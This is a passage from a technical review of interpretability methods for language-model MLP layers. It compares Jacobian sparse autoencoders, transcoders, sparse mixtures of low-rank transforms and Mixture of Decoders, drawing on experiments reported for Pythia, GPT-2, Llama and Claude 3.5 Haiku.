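Farnik and colleagues trained their SAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using k = 32 and 300 million tokens. For the largest model, each SAE had about 65,000 features, 64 times the dimension of the residual stream.

To choose λ, they plotted the share of active links larger than 0.01 against the damage to the model's predictions. With a small λ, the SAEs behaved like ordinary ones, and with λ above about 1, every quality measure got worse. They chose 0.5 for Pythia-410M and 1 for the smaller models. At these values, the SAEs had far fewer large links between them than ordinary SAEs do. They show this in bar charts for a range of thresholds but don't give exact figures.

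They do give typical link sizes. For each pair of features that were ever active together, they averaged the link's absolute size over a sample of web text. The table shows the median and mean of these averages.

| Model and layer | Median link | Mean link |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

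The strongest links on Pythia-410M reach about 0.4, nearly 600 times the median. Unlike sparsely connected transcoders, Jacobian sparse autoencoders have weak links that are small but not exactly zero, because nothing in the training makes them zero. Calling a Jacobian sparse therefore requires choosing a threshold below which links don't count.

This choice matters because the penalty might shrink all the links together. Suppose an output feature has links of 0.4, 0.02 and 0.02. Dividing all three by four gives 0.1, 0.005 and 0.005, so the number above 0.01 drops from three to one, although the output feature still depends on the same inputs in the same proportions. Training can't achieve this only by rescaling the feature activations, because Farnik and colleagues fix the length of every decoder vector at 1, but it could still favour features whose links are all weak.

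They test for this with norms of the Jacobian, which measure its overall size. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of all entries. Higher norms depend more on the largest entries, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For example, four links of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an L1 norm of 0.7 and an L∞ norm of 0.4. Halving every link halves both norms, but removing the three weak links lowers only the L1 norm, to 0.4. On layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the penalty made the Jacobian slightly smaller overall, but it mainly weakened the small links relative to the large ones.

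This is good evidence that the penalty does more than shrink the links, though it comes from one layer of the smallest model. In *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik warns that shrinking can distort the threshold measure and leaves proper evaluation of sparsity to future work. She also tried about a dozen other penalties and slightly preferred one called SCAD, which stops growing for large entries and so shrinks strong links less.

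### A control on random models

The same objection weakens Farnik and colleagues' comparison of trained and randomized models. They repeated the SAE training on Pythia models whose weights they had reset to random values. The links were sparser in the trained models, for both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs, and the penalty made a bigger difference in the trained models. They conclude that sparse links reflect something the model learned.

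A control like this is needed because description scores can't distinguish trained transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues, whose earlier work Farnik and colleagues cite, found that SAEs get roughly equal scores on both.

A commenter on the post pointed out that training could have made the MLP layer's output smaller without changing anything else. Every link would shrink, fewer would pass the threshold, and the trained model would look sparser. The commenter suggested a measure that ignores scale, such as the ratio of the L1 and L2 norms, but noted that stretching the model's activations in one direction would change even this measure.

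Farnik agreed with much of this. She thought dividing by the L4 or L∞ norm was more promising, because the L2 norm depends too much on the many small entries. She also said the random-model result wasn't central to the paper. Without such a check, the control is only weak evidence that the links reflect learned structure.

### What the penalty costs

At the chosen values of λ, reconstruction error and replacement loss are only slightly worse than for ordinary SAEs. As λ rises, almost all of the added damage is to the output SAE. The plot used to choose λ for Pythia-410M averages the two SAEs' loss scores, so if only one SAE gets worse, its score worsens by twice as much as the average does.

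Farnik and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possibility is that the output SAE lowers the penalty by leaving out parts of the output that depend on many input features. The links would then look sparse partly because of this omission.

Jacobian SAE features are about as easy to describe as those of ordinary SAEs. Their fuzzing scores were very similar on every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410M and all layers of Pythia-70M. A commenter said the work would be more convincing if it showed a clear gain on some measure of interpretability or a compelling example, and Farnik "completely" agreed.

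### Small changes and large ones

A link is a slope, so it predicts only the effect of a small change. If a small change in an input feature has no effect on an output feature but a larger one does, the link is zero even though the output depends on the input. Farnik and colleagues checked how often this happens on layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They lowered one input feature by 1, a large change given that the median activation is 2.5, and compared the change in an output feature with the size of the link. The two nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million pairs.

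They also traced the output feature over a wide range of activations of the input feature. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% gave a straight line, 10% gave a JumpReLU shape, with a jump at some threshold, and 2% gave another shape. Straight lines were more common with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones. The MLP layer is the same in both cases, so the penalty leads to features along which the layer behaves more linearly.

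The 97.7% is less reassuring than it sounds, because most links are close to zero and much of the agreement consists of correctly predicting almost no change. The errors are also serious, because a near-zero link can miss a large effect. On layer 3 of Pythia-70M, 2.1% of pairs had a link near zero but a large change in the output feature. Typically, the input feature's value was just above a point where the output feature jumps, and lowering it by 1 switched the output feature off.

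Of the 1,024 active pairs per token, 2.1% is about 20 missing links. That matters little if we keep hundreds of links, but a lot if we want to explain a token with a few dozen. The test also changes only one input feature at a time, so it can't detect output features that respond only when several inputs change together.

### Removing the weak links

If the weak links don't matter, deleting them should have little effect on the model's predictions. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCALAR* on a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They ranked all links between an input SAE and an output SAE by their influence over a sample of text. They then kept only the strongest n links, recalculated each output feature from the input features still linked to it, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. They repeated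 this for many values of n and used the area under the resulting curve as the score, which is low when a few links are enough to keep the predictions close to the original.

Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary TopK SAEs when summed over the four layers, but they were better only at layer 1 (by 24.5%) and layer 2 (by 9.6%). They were 14% worse at layer 3. At layer 0 their score was about seven times as high, where lower is better, and Fillingham and colleagues suspect a badly chosen λ. Scores at that layer were so small that this hardly affected the total. The researchers chose the nonzero λ that scored best at each layer, which favours the Jacobian SAEs.

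A variant of the test helps explain this modest result. It measures the divergence from the model with both SAEs inserted and all links intact, which largely removes the SAEs' own reconstruction error from the score. At layer 2, the strongest penalty improved this score more than tenfold but made the score against the original model about 2.6 times worse. The penalty concentrated the layer's computation in a few links, but the SAEs became so inaccurate that the gain was lost. At layer 3, no value of λ helped, even in this variant.

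A model this small may not be representative, but the result shows that two SAEs can have very sparse links between them and still describe the layer poorly. Counting small Jacobian entries is therefore not enough to evaluate them.

Fillingham and colleagues also worked out the Jacobian for a whole MLP block, which includes the normalisation before the layer and the connection that carries the residual stream around it:

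J_active = E · (I + W_2 · diag(φ′) · W_1 · diag(h′)) · D

Here I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the part that bypasses the layer, and h′ is the slope of the normalisation. This form requires a normalisation that treats each entry separately, so they replaced the usual LayerNorm with DynamicTanh and fine-tuned the model. They considered LayerNorm's Jacobian too large to compute during training. This seems too pessimistic, because that Jacobian has the form D(I − R), where D is diagonal and R has rank 2, and multiplying it by 32 decoder columns takes little compute.

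### Describing a link

Farnik and colleagues looked at the 32 pairs of features with the strongest average links and found that the pairs generally made sense. In one pair from Pythia-410M, both features are active just before the "'t" in words like "didn't" and "couldn't", and the link between them is about 0.4. The features in three other pairs respond to the prefix "non-", text about food service, and parts of German names, respectively.

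In these pairs, the output feature means the same as the input feature. For one passage with "non-", the link is 0.253 and the input feature's highest activation is 16.6. Their product is 4.2, almost exactly the output feature's highest activation of 4.1. If both peaks are on the same token, this one link accounts for the output feature's whole activation there. But it only shows that the layer maps a "non-" feature in its input to a "non-" feature in its output.

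In one slightly more informative pair, the input feature responds weakly to "there" and strongly to a "may" or "would" that follows it, while the output feature responds to both.

In a comment on the post, Balagansky, another researcher in the field, suggested matching each output feature with the most similar input feature as a good baseline. For pairs like "non-", this baseline might find the same links without a Jacobian. The interesting links would be those it misses, where the layer combines several features into a new one.

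Links are also harder to describe than features because the link and the activations of the two features it connects all change from token to token. Farnik and colleagues expected the three to rise and fall together, but on a small sample from Pythia-70M most of the correlations were only around 0.1. Strong activation of the input feature may therefore be a poor guide to when the link is strong. They call the problem of interpreting pairs "very subtle and complex" and leave it to future work.

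The number of possible links is another obstacle. With 65,536 features in each SAE, there are about 4.3 billion possible pairs of input and output features. Most pairs are rarely or never active together, and half of those observed in the Pythia-410M sample occurred six times or fewer.

### Gated MLP layers

All of these experiments used plain MLP layers, not the gated kind common in newer models. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most widely used gated version. Farnik and colleagues expected that extending the method to gated layers would be fairly easy, but nobody seems to have published such an extension.

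The formula is indeed not the difficulty. With g = W_gate·x̂ and u = W_up·x̂, each neuron's activation is σ(g)·u, and the product rule gives

J_active = E · W_down · [diag(σ′(g)·u) · W_gate + diag(σ(g)) · W_up] · D

where σ′(g)·u multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. This takes four matrix multiplications instead of three. *Chaos in reason* (2026) already differentiates SwiGLU layers in this way, to measure how much each layer amplifies small changes.

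It is less certain that gated layers have sparse links. In a comment on the post, Dunefsky, the first author of the 2024 transcoder paper, cited evidence, including his own unpublished results, that transcoders work less well on models with gated MLPs. He suggested that gated layers may be flexible enough to keep both transcoders and Jacobian SAEs from finding a sparse mapping.

The near-linearity result may not hold for gated layers either. In a gated neuron, one input feature can change both factors of the product. Suppose g and u both equal the feature's activation s, and σ is ReLU, so the neuron computes s² for positive s. At s = 2.5 the slope is 5, but lowering s by 1 reduces the neuron's activation by only 4, from 6.25 to 2.25. The slope therefore overstates the effect by a quarter. Someone would have to measure how often this happens in real gated layers.

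### Can we compare them with transcoders?

Farnik and colleagues give no numerical comparison with transcoders. They argue that a transcoder feature shows that the layer does some computation related to a concept, whereas a link shows which input features an output feature came from. They think a meaningful comparison would first need much more general automatic methods for describing circuits. Balagansky disagreed, because both methods are meant to find interpretable circuits, and he wanted to see how those circuits differ.

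The argument holds for sparsity, because there is no common scale on which to compare 32 active transcoder features with 1,024 links of various strengths. But Jacobian SAEs and transcoders can be compared on how easily their features can be described. Paulo and colleagues found transcoder features significantly easier to describe than SAE features from the same model and data. Jacobian SAE features score about the same as ordinary SAE features, so they would probably also score lower than transcoder features.

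We could also compare mechanisms directly by changing the layer's input slightly and measuring how well each method predicts the change in the output. Jacobian SAEs should do well for changes along their active input features, since the links come from the layer's own Jacobian. But with 32 active input features, the links cover at most 32 directions of change on any one token, which is the same rank limit as a transcoder with 32 active features.

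## Sparse mixtures of low-rank linear transforms

A transcoder feature always writes to the residual stream along the same direction. In a preliminary update from July 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead replace the MLP layer with a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), whose units are larger than transcoder features. Each unit is a linear map that is active on only some tokens and can write in different directions depending on its input.

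### Lookup tables for addition

Part of the motive for these mixtures comes from how transcoders represent addition. When Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders to study how a model adds, they found features such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", which is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and signals to later layers that the answer ends in 5. Covering every ordered pair of last digits this way takes 100 features. Together they give the correct last digit for each pair, but they don't represent the rule that connects the pairs.

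Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple operation performs addition. Suppose each digit n lies at 36n degrees on a circle. Adding 9 is then a rotation by 324 degrees. This moves 6 from 216 degrees to 540, which is the same position as 180, where 5 lies. The same rotation works for every starting digit, so ten rotations replace 100 table entries. For the last two digits, 100 rotations would replace 10,000 entries.

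The objection may not apply equally to every transcoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues traced addition to 28 neurons in a single MLP layer. These neurons write to a low-dimensional subspace and fall into groups with different periods, much as the circle picture would suggest. Shabalin and Piotrowski then found that in three public transcoders, most of the features writing to this subspace closely matched one of those neurons. Removing the contributions of the matching features cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. So the transcoder features that matter most for addition can closely match the model's own neurons.

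Lindsey and colleagues object more generally that transcoders "shatter" computation into very small pieces. They mention feature splitting, where several narrow features represent parts of one broader concept, and absorption, where a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature activates instead. They also expect that capturing all of a model's MLP computation this way would take an astronomical number of features, with far more parameters than the model itself.

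### How a transform works

A MOLT computes

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t·x − b_t) · U_t V_t x

where x is the MLP layer's input and the sum runs over all transforms t. The first factor is a single number, the transform's activation. The vector e_t and threshold b_t determine when the transform is active, and φ is an activation function that returns zero for most transforms on any one token. The second factor is the linear map. V_t reduces x to r numbers, and U_t turns those r numbers back into a vector of the residual stream's size, so U_tV_t has rank r at most.

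In the addition example, one transform could be active when the second number ends in 9. Its V would read the two coordinates of the first number's position on the circle, and its U would write the rotated position. This transform would have rank 2 and handle ten additions.

Training pushes f(x) towards the MLP layer's output, as for a transcoder, and adds a sparsity penalty on

‖U_tV_t‖_F · φ(e_t·x − b_t)

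for each transform. The Frobenius norm ‖U_tV_t‖_F is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Lindsey and colleagues apply either an L1 penalty or a tanh to this product. Without the norm, training could halve a transform's activation and double its matrix, which would leave the output unchanged and halve an L1 penalty. The norm cancels this out, much as the length of the decoder vector does in some transcoders.

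A side effect of using the norm is that the L1 penalty favors combining operations that are often needed on the same tokens, even if they are unrelated. For example, 32 rank-1 transforms, each with a norm of 1 and an activation of 1, have a total penalty of 32. If their matrices act on perpendicular directions, a single rank-32 transform with a norm of √32 can replace them, which reduces the penalty to about 5.7. Cross-layer transcoders get the same kind of reduction for writing to many layers. Here, the rank limits how much one transform can combine.

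We can describe a transcoder feature by saying when it is active and what its decoder vector promotes. A transform needs a different description because it has no fixed output. For example, the "+9" transform writes "5" after reading "6" and "1" after reading "2", but we can see this only if we already know which directions stand for which digits. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intend MOLTs to be used with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one before the layer and one after it, so that the SAE features supply the concepts and the transforms connect them.

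A transform can be compared to an attention head. A head has an attention pattern, which determines where it reads from, and a fixed matrix, which determines what it does with the information. A transform similarly has an activation and a fixed matrix, but it works within a single token.

### What a transform costs

Let d be the dimension of the residual stream. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which together have 2d parameters, ignoring the bias. A transform of rank r has rd parameters in U, rd in V and d in e, or (2r + 1)d in total. This is as many parameters as r + ½ transcoder features have.

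Giving every transform full rank would be out of the question if each had its own weights. With d = 4,000, a full matrix has 16 million parameters, so 100,000 of them would need 1.6 trillion. A rank-32 transform needs about 260,000. (The Mixture of Decoders, a closely related design, gets full rank by sharing weights between transforms.)

Lindsey and colleagues got their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku from a mixture of ranks:

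| Rank | Number of transforms | Cost in transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | N | 512.5N |
| 256 | 2N | 513N |
| 128 | 4N | 514N |
| 64 | 8N | 516N |
| 32 | 16N | 520N |
| All | 31N | 2,575.5N |

Each rank gets almost the same share of the parameters. Raising N makes a MOLT larger without changing these proportions. Each increase of N by one adds 31 transforms, which together have about as many parameters as 2,576 transcoder features, or 83 features per transform on average. Mixing ranks worked better than using a single rank with the same total number of parameters, but the possible mixtures had not been fully explored.

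### Reconstruction error on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the main experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders of several sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They matched parameter counts between the two designs and lengthened training in proportion to size, so each fourfold increase in compute meant twice the parameters and twice the training steps.

At equal L0 and size, the MOLTs had significantly lower mean squared error than the transcoders. Even the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Since 1,024 is 4⁵, those transcoders had 2⁵ = 32 times as many parameters and training steps. The largest transcoders had about 10 million features, so the smallest MOLTs must have had as many parameters as a transcoder with about 310,000 features, which corresponds to roughly 3,800 transforms.

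The transcoders' error also seemed to level off at the largest sizes, while the MOLTs' did not. Lindsey and colleagues caution that poor tuning might explain the levelling off.

This is a very large advantage in reconstruction error, but the update does not show how much Haiku's predictions worsen when a MOLT replaces the layer. The results for end-to-end SAEs and thresholded neurons showed that one replacement can have a higher reconstruction error than another and still do less damage to predictions.

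The comparison also uses plain transcoders rather than skip transcoders, whose added matrix handles any linear operation that is the same on every token. With d = 4,000, the matrix has as many parameters as 2,000 features, which is less than 1% of even the smallest transcoder here. A MOLT can do something similar with a few high-rank transforms that are active on most tokens. Some of its advantage may therefore come from linear operations that a skip transcoder could handle with few added parameters, and a comparison with skip transcoders would show how much.

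### Is it fair to compare at equal L0?

L0 counts a transform as one unit, just like a transcoder feature. Suppose a transcoder and a MOLT each have 50 active units. The transcoder computes its output with 50 encoder vectors and 50 decoder vectors. If the MOLT's active transforms are typical of the mixture above, they have as many parameters as 4,150 transcoder features. Even if all 50 transforms have rank 32, they have as many parameters as 1,625 features. The average is probably above 4,150, because Lindsey and colleagues found that higher-rank transforms tend to be active more often.

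So at equal L0, a MOLT uses far more parameters on each token than a transcoder does. Matching the total number of parameters doesn't remove this advantage, since most of a transcoder's parameters belong to inactive features. One can instead match active parameters, as *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) does when it trains sparse mixtures of experts (sets of small networks of which only a few run on each token) to imitate MLP layers. By that measure, the fair comparison for a MOLT with 50 active transforms would be a transcoder with thousands of active features.

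The MOLT, however, needs fewer arithmetic operations. A transcoder has to check all its features to find the 50 active ones, which takes about 310,000 dot products at the smallest size in the Haiku experiment. The MOLT checks 3,800 conditions, and applying 50 average transforms takes the equivalent of about 8,300 more dot products. Its total is about 12,000, or 26 times fewer than the transcoder's.

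Neither count settles the matter for interpretability, where L0 is supposed to measure how much a person has to read. The answer then depends on how long the description of a transform is. We can write any transform of rank r as r smaller pieces that share one activation:

φ(e·x − b) · Σ_j (v_j·x) u_j

Here v_j is row j of V and u_j is column j of U. Describing every piece of 50 average transforms would take over 4,000 descriptions, so the transcoder's explanation would be far shorter. But the pieces aren't natural units, because we can mix the rows of V and undo the mixing in U without changing the transform. A good description might ignore them. For example, "rotate the digit by 324 degrees" completely describes a rank-2 matrix, and an equally short phrase might be enough for some matrices of rank 512.

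A comparison of MOLTs with transcoders should also include the SAEs that MOLTs depend on. Interpreting a MOLT's transforms requires active features on both sides of the layer, and the SAEs that supply those features have their own reconstruction errors. Transcoders don't need SAEs to show what their features read and write.

Equal L0 is therefore a fair basis for comparison only if people can describe most transforms about as briefly as they can describe features. The Haiku result shows that MOLTs make better use of parameters and training compute, but it doesn't show whether they also give a shorter explanation.

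### Why the Jacobian can have high rank

On any one token, the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed its number of active features. To see why a MOLT escapes this limit, take one active transform and change x slightly. The output changes for two reasons: the linear map receives a different input, and the activation itself changes. With a for the activation and a′ for the slope of φ, the transform's Jacobian is

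a·UV + a′·(UVx)eᵀ = U · [a·V + a′·(Vx)eᵀ]

The right-hand side is U times another matrix, and U has only r columns, so the product has rank at most r. The Jacobian of the whole MOLT can therefore have rank up to the sum of the ranks of its active transforms, but never more than d.

With 1,000 equal singular values, 50 active transcoder features could reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.22. Ten transforms of rank 32 could reach √(320/1,000), or about 0.57.

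A higher limit doesn't guarantee a better match, since a high-rank matrix can still be the wrong one. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared each replacement's Jacobian with the MLP layer's on individual data points in the 18-layer research model from *Circuit Tracing*, then averaged the similarities. At equal L0, the MOLTs' Jacobians were substantially more similar to the MLP layer's than the transcoders' were. They had not yet run this test on Haiku, so their best evidence on reconstruction and their evidence on mechanism come from different models.

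Jacobian similarity was lower for larger transcoders but more stable across sizes for MOLTs. The rank limit can't explain the transcoders' decline, because it depends on the number of active features, not the total number. One possible explanation is that a larger transcoder has room for more features that are narrow, like the datapoint features in Olah's toy model, which produce the right output with the wrong slopes. If so, adding features to a transcoder would improve its reconstruction while making its mechanism less faithful.

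The gap between the two designs at a given size is harder to interpret. At equal L0, the MOLT can again use more parameters on each token, and here the extra rank raises its maximum possible score. The MOLT could use some of that rank to copy the small singular values that Olah attributes to superposition, which would raise its score without improving the explanation.

The test also covers only very small changes to the input. Realistic changes, such as removing one SAE feature, would show whether transforms switch on and off in the right places.

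### When a transform is active, and what it does

The first half of a transform's description is the condition under which it is active. Lindsey and colleagues looked for this condition as they would for a transcoder feature, by reading passages that activate the transform. The conditions were similar to those of features. Transforms in early layers responded to particular tokens, and those in middle and later layers to more abstract properties of the context.

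The conditions for high-rank transforms seemed about as interpretable as those for rarer transforms and transcoder features, although high-rank transforms are active more often and so might be expected to have vague conditions. One high-rank transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. These judgements come from reading examples, and the update gives no detection or fuzzing scores to compare with those of transcoders.

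It was harder to work out what the transforms do. Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream just before and just after the MOLT. For each transform, they then looked for the pairs of features with the strongest connection,

(target feature's encoder vector) · U_tV_t · (source feature's decoder vector)

If the "+9" transform were real, this list should contain "6" with "5", "2" with "1" and so on. In practice, the lists were hard to interpret, presumably because of interference weights, which are connections that appear strong but play no useful part in the computation. The formula doesn't account for whether the two features ever occur together, or whether the transform is active when they do.

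Knowing that a transform is active on Spanish text tells us very little about what it does there. It might translate, adjust grammar or do several unrelated things that are useful for Spanish text. A transcoder feature active on the same text would at least have a single output direction to inspect.

### Transforms as labels in an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues had more success studying transforms on particular prompts. Unlike a transcoder feature, a transform has no decoder vector, so it can't be a node in an attribution graph. The nodes are SAE features instead, and each edge is labeled with the transforms that helped produce it.

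The formula for a MOLT shows why such labels make sense. If we hold every transform's activation at its value on the prompt, the MOLT becomes an ordinary linear map. The influence of a source feature on a target feature then splits into one term for each active transform:

(source activation) × (transform activation) × (target encoder · U_tV_t · source decoder)

Another term covers the direct path around the MLP layer. Suppose the source feature has an activation of 2. If the direct connection is 0.1, the direct path contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Transform A, with an activation of 1.5 and a connection of 0.4, contributes 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. Transform B, with an activation of 0.5 and a connection of −0.2, contributes 2 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.2. The direct path and B cancel, so the edge's total strength of 1.2 equals A's contribution. Only features and transforms that are active on the prompt count,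 which removes most of the misleading connections.

If we hold the activations fixed, the graph shows that A carried the edge but not why A was active. Attribution graphs have the same limitation for attention heads when researchers hold the attention patterns fixed. For a transform, we can partly explain the activation by calculating how much each source feature contributed to e_t·x, since e_t is an ordinary direction.

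Lindsey and colleagues report that they could interpret the computations performed by some transforms in these graphs, but others were less clear. Many edges ran through transforms that were active on key words such as "is" or "Assistant", and it's hard to tell from those words what the transforms compute.

Some labels seemed redundant. For example, a "Paris" feature received input from a "France" feature through a "France" transform. That label only repeats that the text is about France. A "capital of" transform would have added information, and we could have checked whether it also leads from "Japan" to "Tokyo". A transcoder feature that is active on "France" and promotes "Paris" would explain as much with a simpler unit. If most transforms were like this one, MOLTs would lose much of their appeal as a way to avoid lookup tables, even if their reconstruction error were low.

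### Combining features and transforms

Lindsey and colleagues also suggest an untested use for MOLTs. An SAE of limited size can't have a feature for every rare concept, so part of each activation vector remains unexplained. They note that this error can be rewritten as a sum of terms, each for one feature and one transform from the previous layer. Some of these terms might be the missing concepts.

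100,000 features and 1,000 transforms give 100 million possible pairs, far more than the number of features in any SAE mentioned so far. A concept too rare to get its own feature could still be represented by a common feature combined with a common transform. In an attribution graph, such a concept would appear as an edge that passes through transforms in two or more consecutive layers with no feature in between. This would be an advantage over transcoders, which need a separate feature for each combination. But it relies on transforms that do the same recognisable thing to many features, and the "France" example is not of that kind.

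Lindsey and colleagues present all of this as unfinished work. They suspect that something like a MOLT will be needed to capture the MLP layers of frontier models with reasonable efficiency. But they say that graphs with transform labels are more unwieldy, and that more work is needed before anyone can conclude that MOLTs are strictly better than transcoders. They also suspect that low rank encourages transforms with narrower and more interpretable roles than full rank would, but they had not compared the two.

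More than a year later, there appears to be no published replication of the results, no official code and no further update on MOLTs from Anthropic. *crosslayer transcoder*, a third-party code repository in early development, lists MOLT among its implemented designs, but this doesn't show how well the method works. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the update's Jacobian measure to compare transcoders with neurons. The case for MOLTs still depends on one group's experiments on two models that outside researchers can't examine.

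## Mixture of Decoders: full-rank experts built from shared weights

MOLTs use low-rank transforms because thousands of separate full-rank matrices would need far too many parameters. The Mixture of Decoders (MxD) in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2025) uses units called experts, each with a full-rank matrix. It saves parameters by making all these matrices rescaled copies of a single one. MxD also keeps a full set of ordinary hidden neurons, which makes it hard to tell how much of the layer's computation the experts account for.

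### How an expert works

In an MLP layer, a decoder is the matrix that maps the hidden neurons back to the residual stream. The original layer has one decoder, while an MxD mixes several on each token. For an input x it computes

z = φ(Eᵀx), a = S(Gᵀx) and MxD(x) = Σ_n a_n · W_nᵀz

The vector z holds the activations of H hidden neurons, as many as in the original layer. The activation function φ is an ordinary one such as GELU, and z is not constrained to be sparse. The gate a has one entry for each of the N experts, and S is TopK, which makes a sparse by keeping K experts active on each token. Each decoder W_n is an H × d matrix, where d is the dimension of the residual stream.

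Oldfield and colleagues build every decoder from one shared matrix D and a short vector c_n that belongs to expert n:

W_n = D·diag(c_n)

Here diag(c_n) is a square matrix with the entries of c_n on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it scales each column of D by one entry of c_n, and each column of D produces one coordinate of the output. So every expert starts from the same vector, Dᵀz, and multiplies each coordinate by its own number. Writing * for entry-by-entry multiplication and C for the matrix whose rows are the vectors c_n, we get

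MxD(x) = Σ_n a_n · (c_n * Dᵀz) = (Cᵀa) * (Dᵀz)

A computer can therefore run the layer without ever building a single W_n.

In a small example with two neurons, two output coordinates and two active experts, D has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and both neurons have an activation of 1. Then Dᵀz = (1 + 3, 2 + 1) = (4, 3). If the experts' scaling vectors are c₁ = (2, 1) and c₂ = (0.5, 3), the first expert's output is (8, 3) and the second's is (2, 9). With gate values of 1 and 2, the total is (8 + 4, 3 + 18) = (12, 21). It is shorter to mix the scaling vectors first, which gives (2 + 1, 1 + 6) = (3, 7), and then multiply elementwise by (4, 3), which gives (12, 21) again.

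Each expert W_n = D·diag(c_n) has the same rank as D if c_n has no zeros. Multiplying a matrix by another can't raise its rank, so the rank of W_n is at most the rank of D. Since D = W_n·diag(1/c_n), the rank of D is also at most the rank of W_n. In GPT-2 the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so an expert can have rank 768, compared with 1 for a transcoder feature. Oldfield and colleagues computed the ranks of the trained experts and found no rank deficiency in any of the four models they tested.

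Despite their high rank, the experts are not independent of each other. An expert in GPT-2 has a decoder with 2.36 million entries but only 768 parameters of its own. In the small example, one expert can double the first coordinate and another can triple the second, but no expert can swap the two, because swapping requires off-diagonal entries.

### What an expert costs

The parameters of an MxD for one layer of GPT-2 add up as follows.

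| Part | Size | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder E | 768 × 3,072 | 2.36 |
| Shared decoder D | 3,072 × 768 | 2.36 |
| Gate G | 768 × 21,490 | 16.50 |
| Scaling vectors C | 21,490 × 768 | 16.50 |
| Total | | 37.73 |

A transcoder with 24,576 features has 2 × 768 × 24,576 parameters, or 37.75 million. Separate decoders for the 21,490 experts would need 21,490 × 3,072 × 768 parameters, or about 50.7 billion. The 86,015 experts that Oldfield and colleagues used on Llama 3.2 3B would need 2.16 trillion for a single layer.

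Each expert adds 768 parameters in G and 768 in C, the same number as a transcoder feature has in its encoder and decoder vectors. So an MxD is about as large as an ordinary MLP layer plus a transcoder with one feature per expert.

As with MOLTs, an MxD and a transcoder of equal size don't use the same number of parameters to produce an output. A transcoder with 32 active units uses 32 × 1,536 parameters, about 49,000. An MxD with 32 active experts uses the same number for its experts plus all 4.7 million in E and D, for a total 97 times as large. Selecting the active units or experts takes further computation in both designs, and Oldfield and colleagues suggest hierarchical gates or faster retrieval methods to reduce it.

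### Gated MLP layers

Because z is an ordinary hidden vector, the design extends to gated MLPs by computing z as the original layer does:

z = ψ(E_gateᵀx) * (Eᵀx) and MxD(x) = (Cᵀa) * (Dᵀz)

where ψ is the gated layer's activation function. The experts and their rank stay the same, and the only addition is a third matrix of ordinary size. A transcoder, by contrast, has to imitate a product of two functions of x with units that each compute only one, which may be part of the reason for Dunefsky's report that transcoders work less well on models with gated layers.

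Oldfield and colleagues also show that the gated hidden layer is a mixture of linear experts, with one expert per neuron. Neuron n's expert is the matrix E with every column except the nth set to zero, so its rank is at most 1. This becomes an MxD-style mixture if the experts share columns through learned scaling vectors and the gate is sparse and non-negative.

### Replacement loss and generated text

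Oldfield and colleagues trained MxDs, transcoders and skip transcoders on four models, each for 480 million tokens of web text. They used TopK in all the designs and chose the number of experts so that MxDs and transcoders had the same number of parameters.

| Model | Parameters per replacement (millions) | Transcoder features | MxD experts | MxD hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 37.7 | 24,576 | 21,490 | 3,072 |
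| Pythia-410M | 67.1 | 32,768 | 28,658 | 4,096 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 268 | 65,536 | 57,330 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 604 | 98,304 | 86,015 | 8,192 |

They plotted the model's cross-entropy loss against K for 60 trained layers. MxDs had lower loss than both baselines at every K, and the ranking was the same for 48 more layers trained at other depths. Their normalised reconstruction error was up to ten times lower. Skip transcoders, which the Haiku experiments on MOLTs left out, did worse than MxDs despite having slightly more parameters (614 million against 604 million on Llama).

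The loss with an MxD was about the same at every K, which may matter more than the ranking. This is useful if few active units are wanted, but it also suggests that most of the experts active at a high K contribute little to the model's predictions.

Small errors add up when a model generates text, since each changed token alters the context for the next. To measure this, Oldfield and colleagues had the original model continue the first four words of 512 passages by 16 tokens. They repeated this with each replacement layer and counted how many continuations still matched the original model's after n tokens. The MxDs did far better than the other designs. In the first six examples they print for Pythia-410M, the MxD version reproduced the whole continuation five times, the transcoder version three times, the skip transcoder version once and an SAE version never. Six prompts are too few to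 rank the designs, but they show how large the differences can be. For a prompt about a Virginia governor, the original model and the MxD version continued that he would not seek re-election in 2020, while the skip transcoder version continued that he was running for president.

All this concerns one replaced layer at a time. In a full replacement model, the errors could build up from layer to layer.

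### What probing and steering measure

The MxDs also had to match the transcoders on interpretability, which Oldfield and colleagues tested in two ways, both with K = 32.

The first test was sparse probing, which checks whether a single unit can detect a known concept. It used 24 yes-or-no tasks about whole passages, such as whether a news article belongs to a given category, and 10 about single tokens. For each task, a separate classifier was trained on each of the 100 units whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. The reported result was the best F1 score on new examples, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On the news categories, the best MxD experts did about as well as the best transcoder features and better than the best TopK SAE features.

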